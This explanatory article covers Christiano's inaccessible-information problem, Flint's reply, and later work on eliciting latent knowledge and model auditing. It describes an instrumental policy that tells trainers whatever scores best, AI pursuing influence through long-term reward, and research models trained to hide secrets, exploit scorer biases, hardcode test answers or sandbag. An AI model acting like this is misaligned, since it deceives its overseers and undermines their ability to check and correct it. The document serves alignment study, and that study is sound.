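# Alex Flint's Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information

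## What did Christiano mean by inaccessible information?

Inaccessible information consists of facts that people cannot check and that an AI system will not report correctly merely because it has learned to report facts they can check. The concept comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with building AI systems that try to do what people want. In *Inaccessible Information*, published on 3 June 2020, Paul Christiano argued that AI systems will probably build up important knowledge of this kind, and that the difficulty of getting it out of them may be central to alignment. Alex Flint answered two days later with *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, which restates the problem using a model that predicts the motions of the planets in a world without Newtonian mechanics. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) were still working on a precise statement of the problem, under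 its later name, Eliciting Latent Knowledge.

Christiano was then at OpenAI, where he led alignment research from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He had previously done a doctorate in learning theory, Daniel Filan said in a later interview with him. Flint describes himself on the Alignment Forum as an independent AI alignment researcher. Both posts appeared on the Forum, a website where researchers publish alignment work, much of it unfinished, and argue about it in the comments. Christiano told one commenter to treat his post mainly as a record of his own thinking.

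A developer trains a machine learning model by giving it inputs, scoring its outputs with a formula called the loss function, and adjusting the numbers inside the model to lower the score. The result is a policy, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Much of the problem Christiano describes arises because the developer can't use the score to choose between two policies whose outputs score equally well, even if they reach those outputs in completely different ways.

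### Checking and transfer

Christiano allows two ways for a fact to be accessible. One is that people can check it directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible information. For example, anyone can find out what Alice says next by waiting to hear it, but nobody can look up what she is thinking. Randomized experiments extend the range of checking somewhat by giving evidence about what Alice would do in various conditions, but only conditions that an experimenter can create. Christiano sets aside how easy a claim is to check and asks only whether someone could test it even once during training.

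The other way information can be accessible is through transfer. The simplest model that provides some accessible fact X will probably provide other things too, and if it also provides Y, then Y is accessible. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the next minute, hour or day. If the simplest model that does this well is an accurate physical simulation, it might still be right when run for a year. Christiano called this sort of transfer "kind of dicey" and said that he did not know whether long-range predictions are accessible.

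Accessible information is the smallest set of facts closed under checking and transfer. This means a fact is accessible if we can reach it through a chain of checks and transfers, each of which may use facts already reached. All other information is inaccessible.

Christiano illustrates the distinction with pairs of questions. "What will Alice say?" is accessible, but "What is Alice thinking?" is probably not. He draws the same contrast between "What's on my financial statement?" and "How much money do I really have?", and between whether an argument is convincing and whether it is correct. The first question in each pair is about something a person can observe, and the second is about the underlying facts.

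Alice's thoughts fail the transfer test even though the simplest way to predict her words might well be to model her thoughts in detail. A good predictor might therefore already contain the answer, but it outputs only sentences that Alice is likely to say. It would need further machinery, which Christiano calls the "last mile", to describe her thoughts in terms that people understand. Without that machinery, her thoughts remain inaccessible, even if the predictor already does nearly all of the work needed to describe them.

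Models acquire inaccessible information because it helps them predict things that developers do check. Similarly, physicists came to believe in electrons because electrons helped explain the behavior of larger objects. Scientific hypotheses do not worry Christiano much because they are usually very simple, but intuitions worry him more. A programmer who feels that some code will be hard to maintain may be unable to justify the feeling except by saying that such feelings have been right before. A large trained model could have a great many beliefs with no better justification, and some of them could matter a lot.

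### Is Alice happy?

Christiano's main argument is that training a model to report what it has inferred is harder than it looks. He makes this argument by comparing three models.

The first model, M, reports only accessible facts. It accurately predicts what Alice will say but can't answer "Is Alice happy?" The second, M*, uses all of M's machinery and adds the final step of translating M's representation of Alice's mind into words. M* follows the intended policy. It must be at least somewhat more complex than M, because if the simplest predictor of Alice's words also described her feelings correctly, those feelings would be accessible by transfer. A developer who wants M* therefore needs a loss function that gives M a worse score than M*.

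The developer can easily rule out M by requiring correct answers to checkable questions and plausible, consistent answers to the rest. M fails the second requirement because it produces neither explanations of Alice's feelings nor credible made-up stories about them.

Unfortunately a third model passes. Write L(x, y) for the loss when the model gives output y to input x. Christiano's instrumental policy, which he labels BAD, is

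BAD(x) = the y for which L(x, y) is smallest.

When BAD is asked a question, it gives whichever answer will please the trainers most. M can work out which answer that is because the information is accessible, since the trainers must be able to compute the loss in order to train on it. Suppose Alice tells everybody she is fine and the trainers believe her, but M internally represents her as being in despair. M* answers that she is unhappy, while BAD answers that she is happy because the trainers will find that more believable.

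One reason training might produce BAD is that BAD may be much simpler to specify than M*. M* needs new machinery to translate a complicated internal picture of a mind into English, and presumably other machinery for immune systems and bank accounts. BAD needs only the substitution, and otherwise uses M's existing ability to predict. Christiano did not measure the complexity of either policy, so this is a conjecture, though a natural one. If it is right, training that favors simple models, as Christiano thinks training should for other reasons, would favor BAD.

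The other reason is that BAD should score at least as well as M* on every question once M understands the world and its own training well enough. If M is weak, BAD may score badly because it cannot predict the loss function well enough to exploit it. With a stronger M, BAD gives its honest best estimate on questions the trainers can check, since that scores well, and gives whatever answer scores best on the rest. Christiano expects BAD to match or beat M* by the time the models reach human level.

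BAD could easily do better than M*. The truth sometimes looks wrong, and a loss function based on human judgment will then penalize M* for telling it. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later explainer written under the mentorship of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, gives an example in which a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. The true explanation is that Bob refuses it every third day and today is one of those days. A false explanation, that Bob refuses ice cream when it is cold and today is cold, sounds much better. Careful trainers might avoid rewarding the false explanation, but even perfect care only produces a tie between M* and BAD, and the trainers may then have little control over which one they get.

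One apparent disadvantage of BAD is that it may take more computation to run than M*, even if its description is shorter. BAD works out what is true and then what to say, whereas M* could stop after the first step and report. Christiano thought this difference might be of some use, but he did not see how to exploit it, since developers who chose the model that needed the least computation over the simplest one would probably get a less capable system. A commenter doubted that M* saves much computation, because it must also work out something about what its audience wants in order to choose which true statements to make, how precisely, and with what caveats. The commenter still guessed that M* would usually be faster, because it has fewer answers to choose from.

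### When this becomes dangerous

A model that can't be trusted about Alice's happiness is a disappointing product, but not yet a safety problem. Christiano thinks it becomes one when three conditions hold together.

First, people care about inaccessible facts. They want the world to be in good shape, not just to see smiling faces on cameras. They care about what goes on in other people's minds, and they want to reach correct moral conclusions rather than merely believe they have. If people cared only about things they could check, they could ask an AI system for plans to bring those things about, and inaccessible facts wouldn't matter to them.

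Second, inaccessible information is a competitive advantage. Christiano imagines a company run entirely by A/B tests, trying two versions of something and keeping whichever does better on a metric. This company would use up everything it could not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its research would stop, and it would lose its customers' goodwill and fall out with its regulators. Christiano fears that people who can ask AI systems only about checkable quantities will be in the position of this company, competing against AI systems that take the whole situation into account. Relying on a hard number such as a bank balance may not help, because people can check the statement but may be unable to check who really controls the account or what would happen if they tried to spend the money.

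Third, some AI systems can use inaccessible facts to gain influence. They can do so if some long-term goal is accessible and influence helps to achieve it. For example, a model that learned to predict total reward over the next fifty minutes might generalize to predicting total reward over the next fifty years, and a system that pursued the fifty-year reward would have reason to accumulate resources.

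The third condition shows what Christiano calls the key asymmetry. Suppose an AI system uses a strategy A to gain power for some arbitrary end, such as making paperclips. There may well be a matching strategy A* that would leave people equally competitive and also serve their long-term interests, but it doesn't help them if they cannot recognize it. To recognize it, they need access to one particular quantity, how well a plan serves human flourishing. By contrast, "danger just requires anything to be accessible", as long as that thing rewards seeking influence.

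Christiano leaves open how bad this would be, whether anyone would want to build such systems, and whether anyone would build them by accident.

### What might help

Christiano lists seven possible responses and does not claim that any of them works. Weak models may start out straightforward, in which case developers could use the model from one stage of training to help check the behavior of the next, and so detect a jump to BAD. The extra computation that BAD requires might be turned against it. Honesty might also be made the easiest policy in some other sense. For example, if two models must give the same account without communicating, the truth might be the easiest account to agree on. Christiano thinks this scheme is unlikely to work, but that there are many others like it.

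Christiano also considered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and what its internal states represent. Even a crude understanding of what a policy is doing might be enough to tell M* from BAD. He knew of no concrete proposal for getting that understanding or for using it in training, but he saw no clear obstruction, and he thought some of the obvious obstacles to interpretability in general do not apply to this narrower task. He concluded that interpretability could be part of a solution.

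Christiano is more skeptical of two other ideas. Developers could keep models ignorant of their own training, so that BAD cannot predict the loss, but he regards this as security by obscurity and expects it to break down as models improve. They could also hope that models never build up important inaccessible knowledge, but he doubts this will hold over the long term. The last response is to look for a flaw in the argument, which is informal, and he thinks there is a reasonable chance of finding one.

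Christiano's own favored methods, iterated amplification and debate, do not solve the problem. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, developers train a new model to reproduce the answers, and the process repeats with the improved model. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Christiano expects that either method will eventually encounter knowledge that it fails to bring out. He told one commenter that the answer to a question may depend on features inside a model that were selected only by trial and error, so that nobody can check them and they cannot be reached by transfer from accessible facts. Another commenter described the problem in terms of competition. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can apply everything it has learned directly to that goal, while a system built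 by debate has to work through what would convince a human judge.

Despite this, Christiano still called amplification the best concrete alignment strategy to scale up. He thought that no existing approach made progress on inaccessible information, at least in theory. In the same passage, he made a parenthetical remark about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment. Flint objects to that remark in his reply.

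### Two objections

One commenter questioned the definition, asking why information should count as accessible just because the simplest model provides it. That model might be following BAD, in which case its answers to uncheckable questions could be false. Christiano replied that transfer has to be correct. If a model transfers to outputting 100 kilograms as Neptune's weight, that does not make the weight accessible. The model must output the actual weight, or at least answers that are real evidence about it.

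He also sketched a version he called "more formal but less correct". In this version, each question is a function f from possible worlds to answers, and R is some way of encoding questions. A new question f* is accessible by transfer if it has an encoding r* such that the simplest function that takes R(f) to the true answer for every accessible f also takes r* to the true answer for f*. That is, someone can phrase the new question so that the simplest function that gives correct answers to all the accessible questions also gives the correct answer to the new one.

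The commenter accepted the clarification and improved the objection. If nobody can tell whether a model has transferred correctly, nobody has reason to trust its answer even when it has, and the information remains inaccessible in every sense that matters to the person asking. This seems right. The definition still holds, but "accessible" then describes what a model would report and gives its users no assurance that the report is correct. This also makes the asymmetry worse, because a system that pursues reward over fifty years only needs its forecasts to be correct, while people who must choose between A and A* also need to know that they are.

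Rohin Shah, who summarized the post in the Alignment Newsletter, was more hopeful about transfer. He often thinks of alignment as approximating what a human would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning transfers well over long periods. He suggested that if AI reasoning also transfers well, the main risk is that a system applies good reasoning to the wrong goal. Still, he found the whole idea "deceptively hard to reason about".

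The second objection is that some of these questions may have no unique true answer. Information can be inaccessible because it takes a lot of work to find or because there is nothing definite to find, and a commenter suspected that Alice's thoughts are often of the second kind. If it is impossible to tell what she is thinking, the idea of one hidden true answer probably doesn't fit her very well. People should then want an AI system that works out what is relevant and helpful to say about her, which is a different task from reporting a fact.

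This is a good objection to the example of Alice, and it makes M* harder to define for questions about minds. It is much weaker against other examples on Christiano's list. There is normally a definite answer to whether a machine part has hidden damage or whether someone has compromised a computer, even when nobody can check it, and BAD would be just as likely to misreport those answers.

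## What does Flint conclude about judging AI by its outputs?

Flint concludes that nobody can tell from a model's outputs alone whether it is honest, and that people therefore have to look inside it. He also reads Christiano's argument as a case against the usual way of building machine learning systems. The first conclusion follows from what Christiano wrote, but the second needs more argument than Flint gives it.

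### Planets without Newton

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint imagines a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a neural network to predict where the planets will go next. Its predictions stay accurate many days ahead, which is enough for anyone who only wants to know where to look in the sky.

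Suppose people also want to know why the planets move as they do. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because he thinks they are the most compact way to predict positions far into the future. But nobody can read the laws off the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. The natural next step is to train a model that outputs both the predictions and a plain-language description of what underlies them.

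The trainers now have to score the descriptions, but they can't compare them with Newton's laws because they don't know those laws. They can score the predictions for accuracy and the descriptions for being short and plausible. This rewards a model for writing short descriptions that people find plausible, which is what Christiano's instrumental policy does. The score doesn't measure whether a description matches how the network predicts the planets. One commenter thought this omission was the bigger problem.

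Another commenter rejected Flint's presumption. People in ancient times predicted the sky without Newton, so a network might use a similar method and contain no law of gravity to extract. This is a fair objection to the example, but it does little to weaken the argument. If the network relies on a complicated set of cycles, an honest description would include them, and trainers who reward short, plausible descriptions would still push the model toward a neater one.

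A more serious weakness of the example is that gravity is too easy to check. If the model announced an inverse-square law, astronomers could calculate orbits from it and compare them with the sky. This would test the law itself and not just its plausibility, and much of Newtonian mechanics would become accessible. This fits Christiano's remark that simple scientific theories worried him less than complex intuitions. People can test a short law by hand, but not thousands of hunches about which code will be hard to maintain. The planetary example shows how the training signal goes wrong, but the worrying cases look more like Alice's state of mind.

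### From outputs to search

Flint describes machine learning as a three-step procedure. First, developers define a space of candidate policies broad enough that at least one probably does what they want. They then set up a way to evaluate any candidate. Finally, they search for a candidate that the evaluation ranks highly.

He points out that this would look odd in a chopstick factory, where one department would make sticks of various shapes and another would send back only scores. Developers work this way because recognizing a good solution is often easier than designing one. Flint wrote that nobody yet knew how to write a program from first principles that tells cats from dogs, but anyone could label some photographs and score programs against the labels.

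Flint thinks that evaluating a model by its outputs doesn't work for honesty. He wants to see that the model is running an algorithm that honestly looks at data, honestly searches for an explanation and honestly reports what it finds. He considers Christiano's post a "compelling knock-down" of black-box design, where designers set up an evaluation and rely on search to find something that scores well, so everything depends on the evaluation.

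There is a gap here, because Christiano's argument is about a loss L(x, y), which depends only on the input x and the output y. BAD does so well under this loss because it only has to pick the best y. If developers instead used a loss L(x, y, h), where h is the model's internal states while it produces the answer, two models that give the same answer could receive different scores. Choosing the most pleasing y would then no longer guarantee the lowest loss. The developers would still be following all three of Flint's steps, but their evaluation would no longer be a black-box one.

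Such a score might not work. Christiano knew of no concrete proposal for one in 2020, and training a model against an inspector may only teach it to satisfy the inspector. But Christiano's argument does not refute this kind of evaluation, so Flint would need another argument to rule out evaluation followed by search in general.

Rohin Shah's summary of the reply in the Alignment Newsletter is more careful at first. Shah says Flint reads Christiano's post as a broad argument against black-box optimization, "where we only look at input-output behavior". The inference is sound with that qualification. But Shah then reports Flint's suggestion that we need to understand how a system works "rather than relying on search". This reintroduces the gap in the inference, because developers could search for a system and also use their understanding of how it works to evaluate it.

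Flint also makes Christiano sound closer to his own view than he was. After saying that we need to look inside the model, Flint writes that "Christiano says as much" and quotes a passage on interpretability. He ends the quotation just before Christiano says that interpretability, together with his other suggestions, could be part of a solution. Christiano therefore treats looking inside as one promising option among several, and a rough look might be enough for him, whereas Flint thinks a clear look is required. Even in the sentences Flint quotes, Christiano is wondering how to integrate an understanding of the model into training, which would amount to search with a better evaluation.

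A later theorem supports the narrower conclusion. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct. Their example is a model trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether code works. All the labels are right, so "say whether the code works" and "say what the engineer would say" get the same score. The two policies give different answers only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

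The theorem covers training that is indifferent between agents that perform equally well, and it establishes only that such training *may* produce an agent that simulates its evaluator. It wouldn't apply if developers had some reason to expect training to favor the honest agent, perhaps because honesty takes less computation. The situation is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, because then every fully capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on interpretability to future work, so their result doesn't cover evaluations that examine the agent's internals.

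### Does looking inside help?

Flint offered no evidence in 2020 that anyone could look inside a model well enough to judge its honesty. Researchers have since compared auditors who see only a model's text with auditors who also see its internal states. The results are less favorable to internal access than Flint's argument might suggest.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one gave advice suited to the user's gender. A smaller model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. When auditors asked the models direct questions, the best output-only methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and for gender. Tools that read internal states also beat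 the simple baseline in those two settings, but by less. No method did well in the basic version of the secret-word setting.

Cywiński and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the tools that look inside the model performed worse. These tools can find knowledge only while it is active, and a model can refuse a question without activating the secret it is withholding.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison. The researchers planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country's interests, and trained each in four ways to get 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, an output-only one that used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

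The inside tools had mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, success was between three and four percentage points lower than with chat alone. One tool altered internal states to make a model more honest, and overall success with it fell to 22.3%. Models altered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued.

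Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators could have the right evidence but miss its meaning. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases. A tool identified internal features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. Flint's hope of looking inside an AI to see how it works assumes that somebody will understand what they see.

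Other studies give more support to inside access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also describe *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues asked four human teams to find a planted objective, and three succeeded.

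A version of the model from that last experiment became the target for the most ambitious study so far. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that turns a model's internal states into ordinary English. It has two parts. A verbalizer V takes an internal state h, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. A reconstructor R takes only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training makes the average of

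‖h − R(V(h))‖²

as small as possible. That is, it rewards descriptions from which R can rebuild the original state. The finished tools recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the states.

The target model had read made-up documents about 52 biases shared by the systems that score AI answers, and had learned to exploit 47 of them while hiding that it did so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it believed the scorers liked chocolate. The auditor had to find the shared motive behind these habits without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools.

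This is evidence that reading internal states can reveal information that questioning misses, although the auditors still failed most of the time. The choice of layer also mattered, since a version of the tool that read a later stage of the model's processing mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them.

### When nobody knows the answer

In these experiments, the experimenters planted the hidden fact, so they could check the answer. This is an important limitation for Christiano's problem, because they would not have that help with inaccessible information.

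One is that planting a fact may leave unusually clear traces. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations, and the tools that examine a model's internals then looked unrealistically effective. Knowledge that a model picks up gradually throughout training could be more spread out and harder to find.

The other is that the experimenters knew which guesses were right, and used this knowledge to tune their methods as well as to grade them. Suppose an auditor gets two answers about how Alice feels, one from a direct question and one from some cleverer method. If nobody can check how she feels, the auditor can't score the methods to decide which to trust. The success of output-only methods in these experiments is therefore weak evidence against Flint.

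Some recent studies test for knowledge that researchers did not plant in the model, but they still use questions with known answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), the secrets were facts on sensitive topics that a developer had trained its own models to conceal. Prompting methods and further training for honesty brought out the most correct facts. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered yes to all 1,200 questions in a test where half the correct answers were no. A simple classifier that read the model's internal states got 89.8% of the questions right. But such classifiers learn from labeled examples, and nobody can supply labels for inaccessible facts.

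In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read English descriptions of its own internal states than when it read the text itself. A much stronger model, given only the text, was more accurate than the small model was with either. So some hidden knowledge may just be knowledge that weak models are bad at reporting. This is little reassurance if Christiano is right that BAD will do better as models get stronger.

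Some evidence also suggests that success with planted behavior doesn't carry over to other behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that look inside a model help predict how its behavior will change when someone edits its prompt. None of the three tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript, though tools of the same kinds had clearly helped with planted behavior.

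*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that an English description can contain enough information to identify an internal state while wrongly explaining what that state does. This resembles the problem with the planets, where Flint's trainers reward descriptions for being plausible rather than true. Here, training rewards them for being useful to the reconstructor, which doesn't require them to be true either. The verbalizer is also a product of Flint's three steps, because training searched for one that scored well.

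The evidence on this is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was noisy. The descriptions also often made false claims about the text. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less informative about a book's period late in training, even as reconstruction kept improving.

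In the case closest to Christiano's, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it did not say so. Anthropic reports that on a well-known set of coding problems, the descriptions showed signs of such suspicion 26% of the time, compared with less than 1% for real conversations. There is no answer key, because nobody can observe what the model believed. The researchers could only change things that ought to affect the belief, for instance by rewriting test prompts to look more realistic, and see whether the readings moved in the expected direction. They generally did, although some differences were within the noise. On one test, however, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. The researchers therefore use the readings to compare conditions, and do not treat 26% as an estimate of how often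 the model suspects a test.

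## Can powerful AI be designed instead of found by search?

Flint explicitly objected to a parenthetical remark in which Christiano summed up the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's approach to inaccessible information as despair plus "hope you can find some other way to produce powerful AI". Flint agreed that much of the institute's research is meant to find a way to build intelligent systems without blindly searching for policies that score well. But he thought it strange to call this a hope, because engineers build most things that way. People designed airplanes, toothbrushes, railroads, microwaves and solar panels from first principles. Some may have used search for a component, but none used it for the whole product.

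This is true, but it doesn't quite answer Christiano, who was talking about powerful AI, not microwaves. His remark depends on whether design can produce AI systems that compete with the ones search produces, and most of the discussion under Flint's post is about that.

### The argument in the comments

Christiano replied that the success of design in other fields is a real reason for hope, but that search works far better than design in AI. He conceded that his wording might have been unfair, since in a sense we already know the other way to build AI, which is to design it ourselves. But he thought "design" was almost another word for "find some way to do it", and that AI has no history of competitive designs to imitate.

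His own optimism about design came from the possibility that AI systems will do the designing, which would let design benefit from large amounts of computing power, as search already does. He said it was completely unclear whether this would be enough for design to beat search. In the meantime, he saw his job as preparing for the worst case, in which search remains dangerous and people use it anyway. If that work began to look hopeless, he would turn to design, and he hoped that by then there would be firmer evidence against search, so that others would switch too.

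Flint accepted nearly all of this. He said Christiano's work would either find a safe way to use search or produce evidence that there isn't one. He described his aim modestly, as getting more people to consider using aspects of design alongside search. He and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about where to put effort and whether design has enough of a track record to count as an alternative.

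Another commenter argued more bluntly that very smart people had spent a long time trying to engineer sophisticated systems without search, and had little success until they started searching on a very large scale. The commenter added that the most sophisticated things people can engineer are still much simpler than brains, so airplanes and microwaves are weak evidence that powerful AI can be designed. Flint called the commenter's history of AI "not such a terrible one-sentence summary" but offered autonomous cars as an exception. He said in 2020 that their builders had designed most of the algorithms and used search only for perception and parts of planning.

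The commenter Vaniver thought the gap between design and search might depend on the part of the system. Vaniver compared two DeepMind game-playing programs. Engineers gave AlphaZero the rules of its games, while MuZero had to learn its own model of how a game works. Both learned most of their skill and easily beat hand-built programs, but MuZero did only somewhat better than AlphaZero. If replacing the last designed part with a learned one gains so little, it may be worth keeping that part designed.

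One commenter questioned this classification, replying that people also designed the training algorithm behind OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, so by this standard nearly all machine learning is a hybrid of search and design. More importantly, the commenter could not see how AlphaZero made any progress on honesty. I can't see any either in the example as Vaniver gave it. Engineers could give AlphaZero the rules of Go because they are short and well known, but nobody can write down the rules that govern Alice's feelings.

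Another respondent accepted that nearly everything is a hybrid of design and search, and said that only biological evolution is search at every level. They still considered the distinction useful, because a design comes with an account of why it will work, while search only finds whatever is there.

The most damaging comment for Flint was that even if people design a learning system and understand every part of it, once it reads a book it contains ideas that nobody put in by hand, which makes it closer to something a search process discovered. Flint answered by separating two levels of search. At the outer level, developers use machine learning to find an AI system that works. At the inner level, the finished system searches for explanations of what it observes and for plans that achieve its goals. He wanted design to play a part at the outer level, and expected any good system to search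 at the inner one.

That answer concedes a lot, because a predictor learns its detailed picture of Alice's mind, and that picture would be just as hard to read if people had designed the learner. The commenter made this point from experience, since they had spent most of their time on an architecture whose learning algorithm is legible and written by hand. They said all the alignment problems, including inaccessible information, were still very hard in that case, although an opaque learning algorithm would make them worse.

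### Artifacts with stories

Flint developed the distinction in *Search versus design*, a follow-up essay from 2020. It describes design as a loop between construction and factorization. In construction, engineers put materials together and find out how they behave. In factorization, they rearrange what they have built into parts that people can describe simply. For example, a programmer might write one long function, revise it until it works, and then split off a piece with a note describing its inputs and outputs. The programmer can then use that piece without remembering how it works inside.

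Flint calls such a note a helpful story, meaning one that is both simple and accurate. A part together with its helpful story is an abstraction layer. For example, people who use a database think about rows and tables, and rarely need to know where its bits are stored in memory. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer built from parts that are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of construction joining them. This limit lets a person check the whole artifact one level at a time.

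A car passes this test, but a tree does not, even after centuries of botany. A neural network that tells cats from dogs falls in between. It has a helpful story, since a picture goes in and a label comes out, but nobody can break it down into parts that each have a helpful story. Flint describes search as construction without factorization. Most of the programs that could do a job are a mess, so a process that scores only performance is unlikely to find one of the few that people can read.

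To show why this matters for trust, Flint imagines needing a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, where a single mistake would kill many living beings. The task is ideal for machine learning because anyone can generate unlimited examples and check every answer. But he would still be uneasy about a network that passed every test, since there would always be longer lists and larger numbers that nobody had tried. To trust it, he would want to take it apart and work out what each piece does.

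One commenter thought the example depended on an artificial condition. Given several million test cases like those the system would meet in use, the commenter would choose the network over a human sorter, and would also avoid building anything in which one wrong output is catastrophic. Flint apologized for the toy problem but maintained that some properties of an advanced AI system must hold at every step, such as never pushing the Earth's temperature outside a survivable range, and that tests alone can't establish them. The commenter replied that a system's motives are not recomputed from scratch with each output, and that a well-meaning human assistant would be welcome without such a guarantee. I think the commenter is right about the example, but a dishonest model, unlike the sorting network, may behave well on every test because it is being tested, so passing millions of tests is weaker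 evidence of how it will behave in use.

Flint proposed automating design. He saw some people, including Christiano, trying to make search trustworthy, and others, including MIRI as he understood it, trying to design intelligent systems by hand. Search gets faster with more computing power, but design by hand is limited by how fast people think. Computers that produced artifacts together with helpful stories might remove that limit. Flint did not know how to build them, but he suggested modifying machine learning to produce stories too, or studying engineers at work and automating parts of what they do.

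Flint briefly studied his own programming, stopping every ten minutes over about five hours to note what he was doing. It felt much more like following familiar recipes than searching, though he allowed that he might be searching unconsciously. He once misread an error code because he assumed that a service followed the usual conventions, and he discovered the mistake only by experimenting. A designer's stories can therefore be wrong too, and designers rely on tests to find the errors.

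### Does it work because of the story?

In a comment on the essay, Christiano asked whether an artifact works because of its story or because of its evaluation. If an engineer calculates the load on a beam and then chooses its thickness, the beam works because of the story, and it may well break if the calculation is wrong. A network that was selected in training for its score works whether or not anyone's account of it is true. Christiano added that searching jointly for a model and a helpful story wouldn't change this, and might be just as bad for safety.

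Flint replied that he had not thought of the story as a cause. An air conditioner runs equally well without its manual, he said, but it matters that the manual describes the machine accurately. He agreed that searching over pairs of artifact and story would fail. The search would need a way to score whether a story faithfully describes how its artifact works, and Flint thought this was itself deeply inaccessible information. The trainers would again be rewarding stories that sound right. He wanted a process that builds the artifact piece by piece and develops the story in parallel.

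Evan Hubinger was more optimistic about search. *Transparency Trichotomy* lays out his three ways to understand a model: inspect it after training, reward it for being transparent during training, or give it a more transparent architecture. Commenting on Flint's essay, he pointed out that developers can turn the first into the second by letting an overseer inspect the model and then training on the overseer's verdict. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* attributes a similar idea to Olah, an interpretability researcher, who wanted to give models feedback on the process behind an answer as well as on the answer itself.

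Flint's argument against pairs applies here only if the overseer's one way to test a story is to judge how it sounds. Sometimes an overseer can also test it by experiment. If the claim is that one part of a network detects quotation marks, researchers can disable that part and see whether the network stops matching them. Such experiments let researchers check some stories about how a large model works, though they won't settle every question about it.

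### Design since 2020

MIRI has since changed its strategy. It says it expects AI systems smarter than humans soon, and that rushing ahead will very likely cause human extinction. It quotes its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in late 2021 that he didn't "actually see a way out through hard work alone". In a 2025 fundraising post, MIRI said the work donations had paid for included alignment research in the past, and technical governance work and a book more recently. The "despair" in Christiano's remark therefore seems fairly accurate in hindsight. This doesn't show that design would fail given enough time, since much of MIRI's worry is about how little time there is.

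Developers of leading models still rely on search, and the models it produces are hard to divide into parts. Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that developers have to produce a single set of model weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints. A change meant to improve one, such as safety, has unpredictable effects on the others. Flint's abstraction layers are meant to prevent this by letting an engineer change one part without thinking about the rest.

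Christiano's AI designers now partly exist. Language models write a great deal of software, often divided into functions with a description of each. But these models were themselves produced by search, so their descriptions are only as trustworthy as the models are. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem because a simple program can verify each step, even if the system that wrote the proof is untrustworthy. In 2020, a commenter on Flint's essay noted that a formal proof can show that code sorts correctly even to someone who doesn't understand the code. This works only where people can state formally what counts as success, which they can do for sorting but not for an honest report of whether Alice is happy.

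The best evidence for combining design with search comes from training models to be easier to understand. The idea was already around in June 2020, when the Alignment Newsletter issue that summarized Christiano and Flint also covered work by Stanislav Böhm and colleagues. They removed most of the connections from small networks so that people could view the entire computation. Shah liked that the method left nothing out, but expected it to become unmanageable for larger models.

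Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took this much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

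One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer detects the opening quotation mark and its type, and a later layer copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. It did, and long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure that nobody trained the model to show is a much better test of an explanation than judging whether it is plausible.

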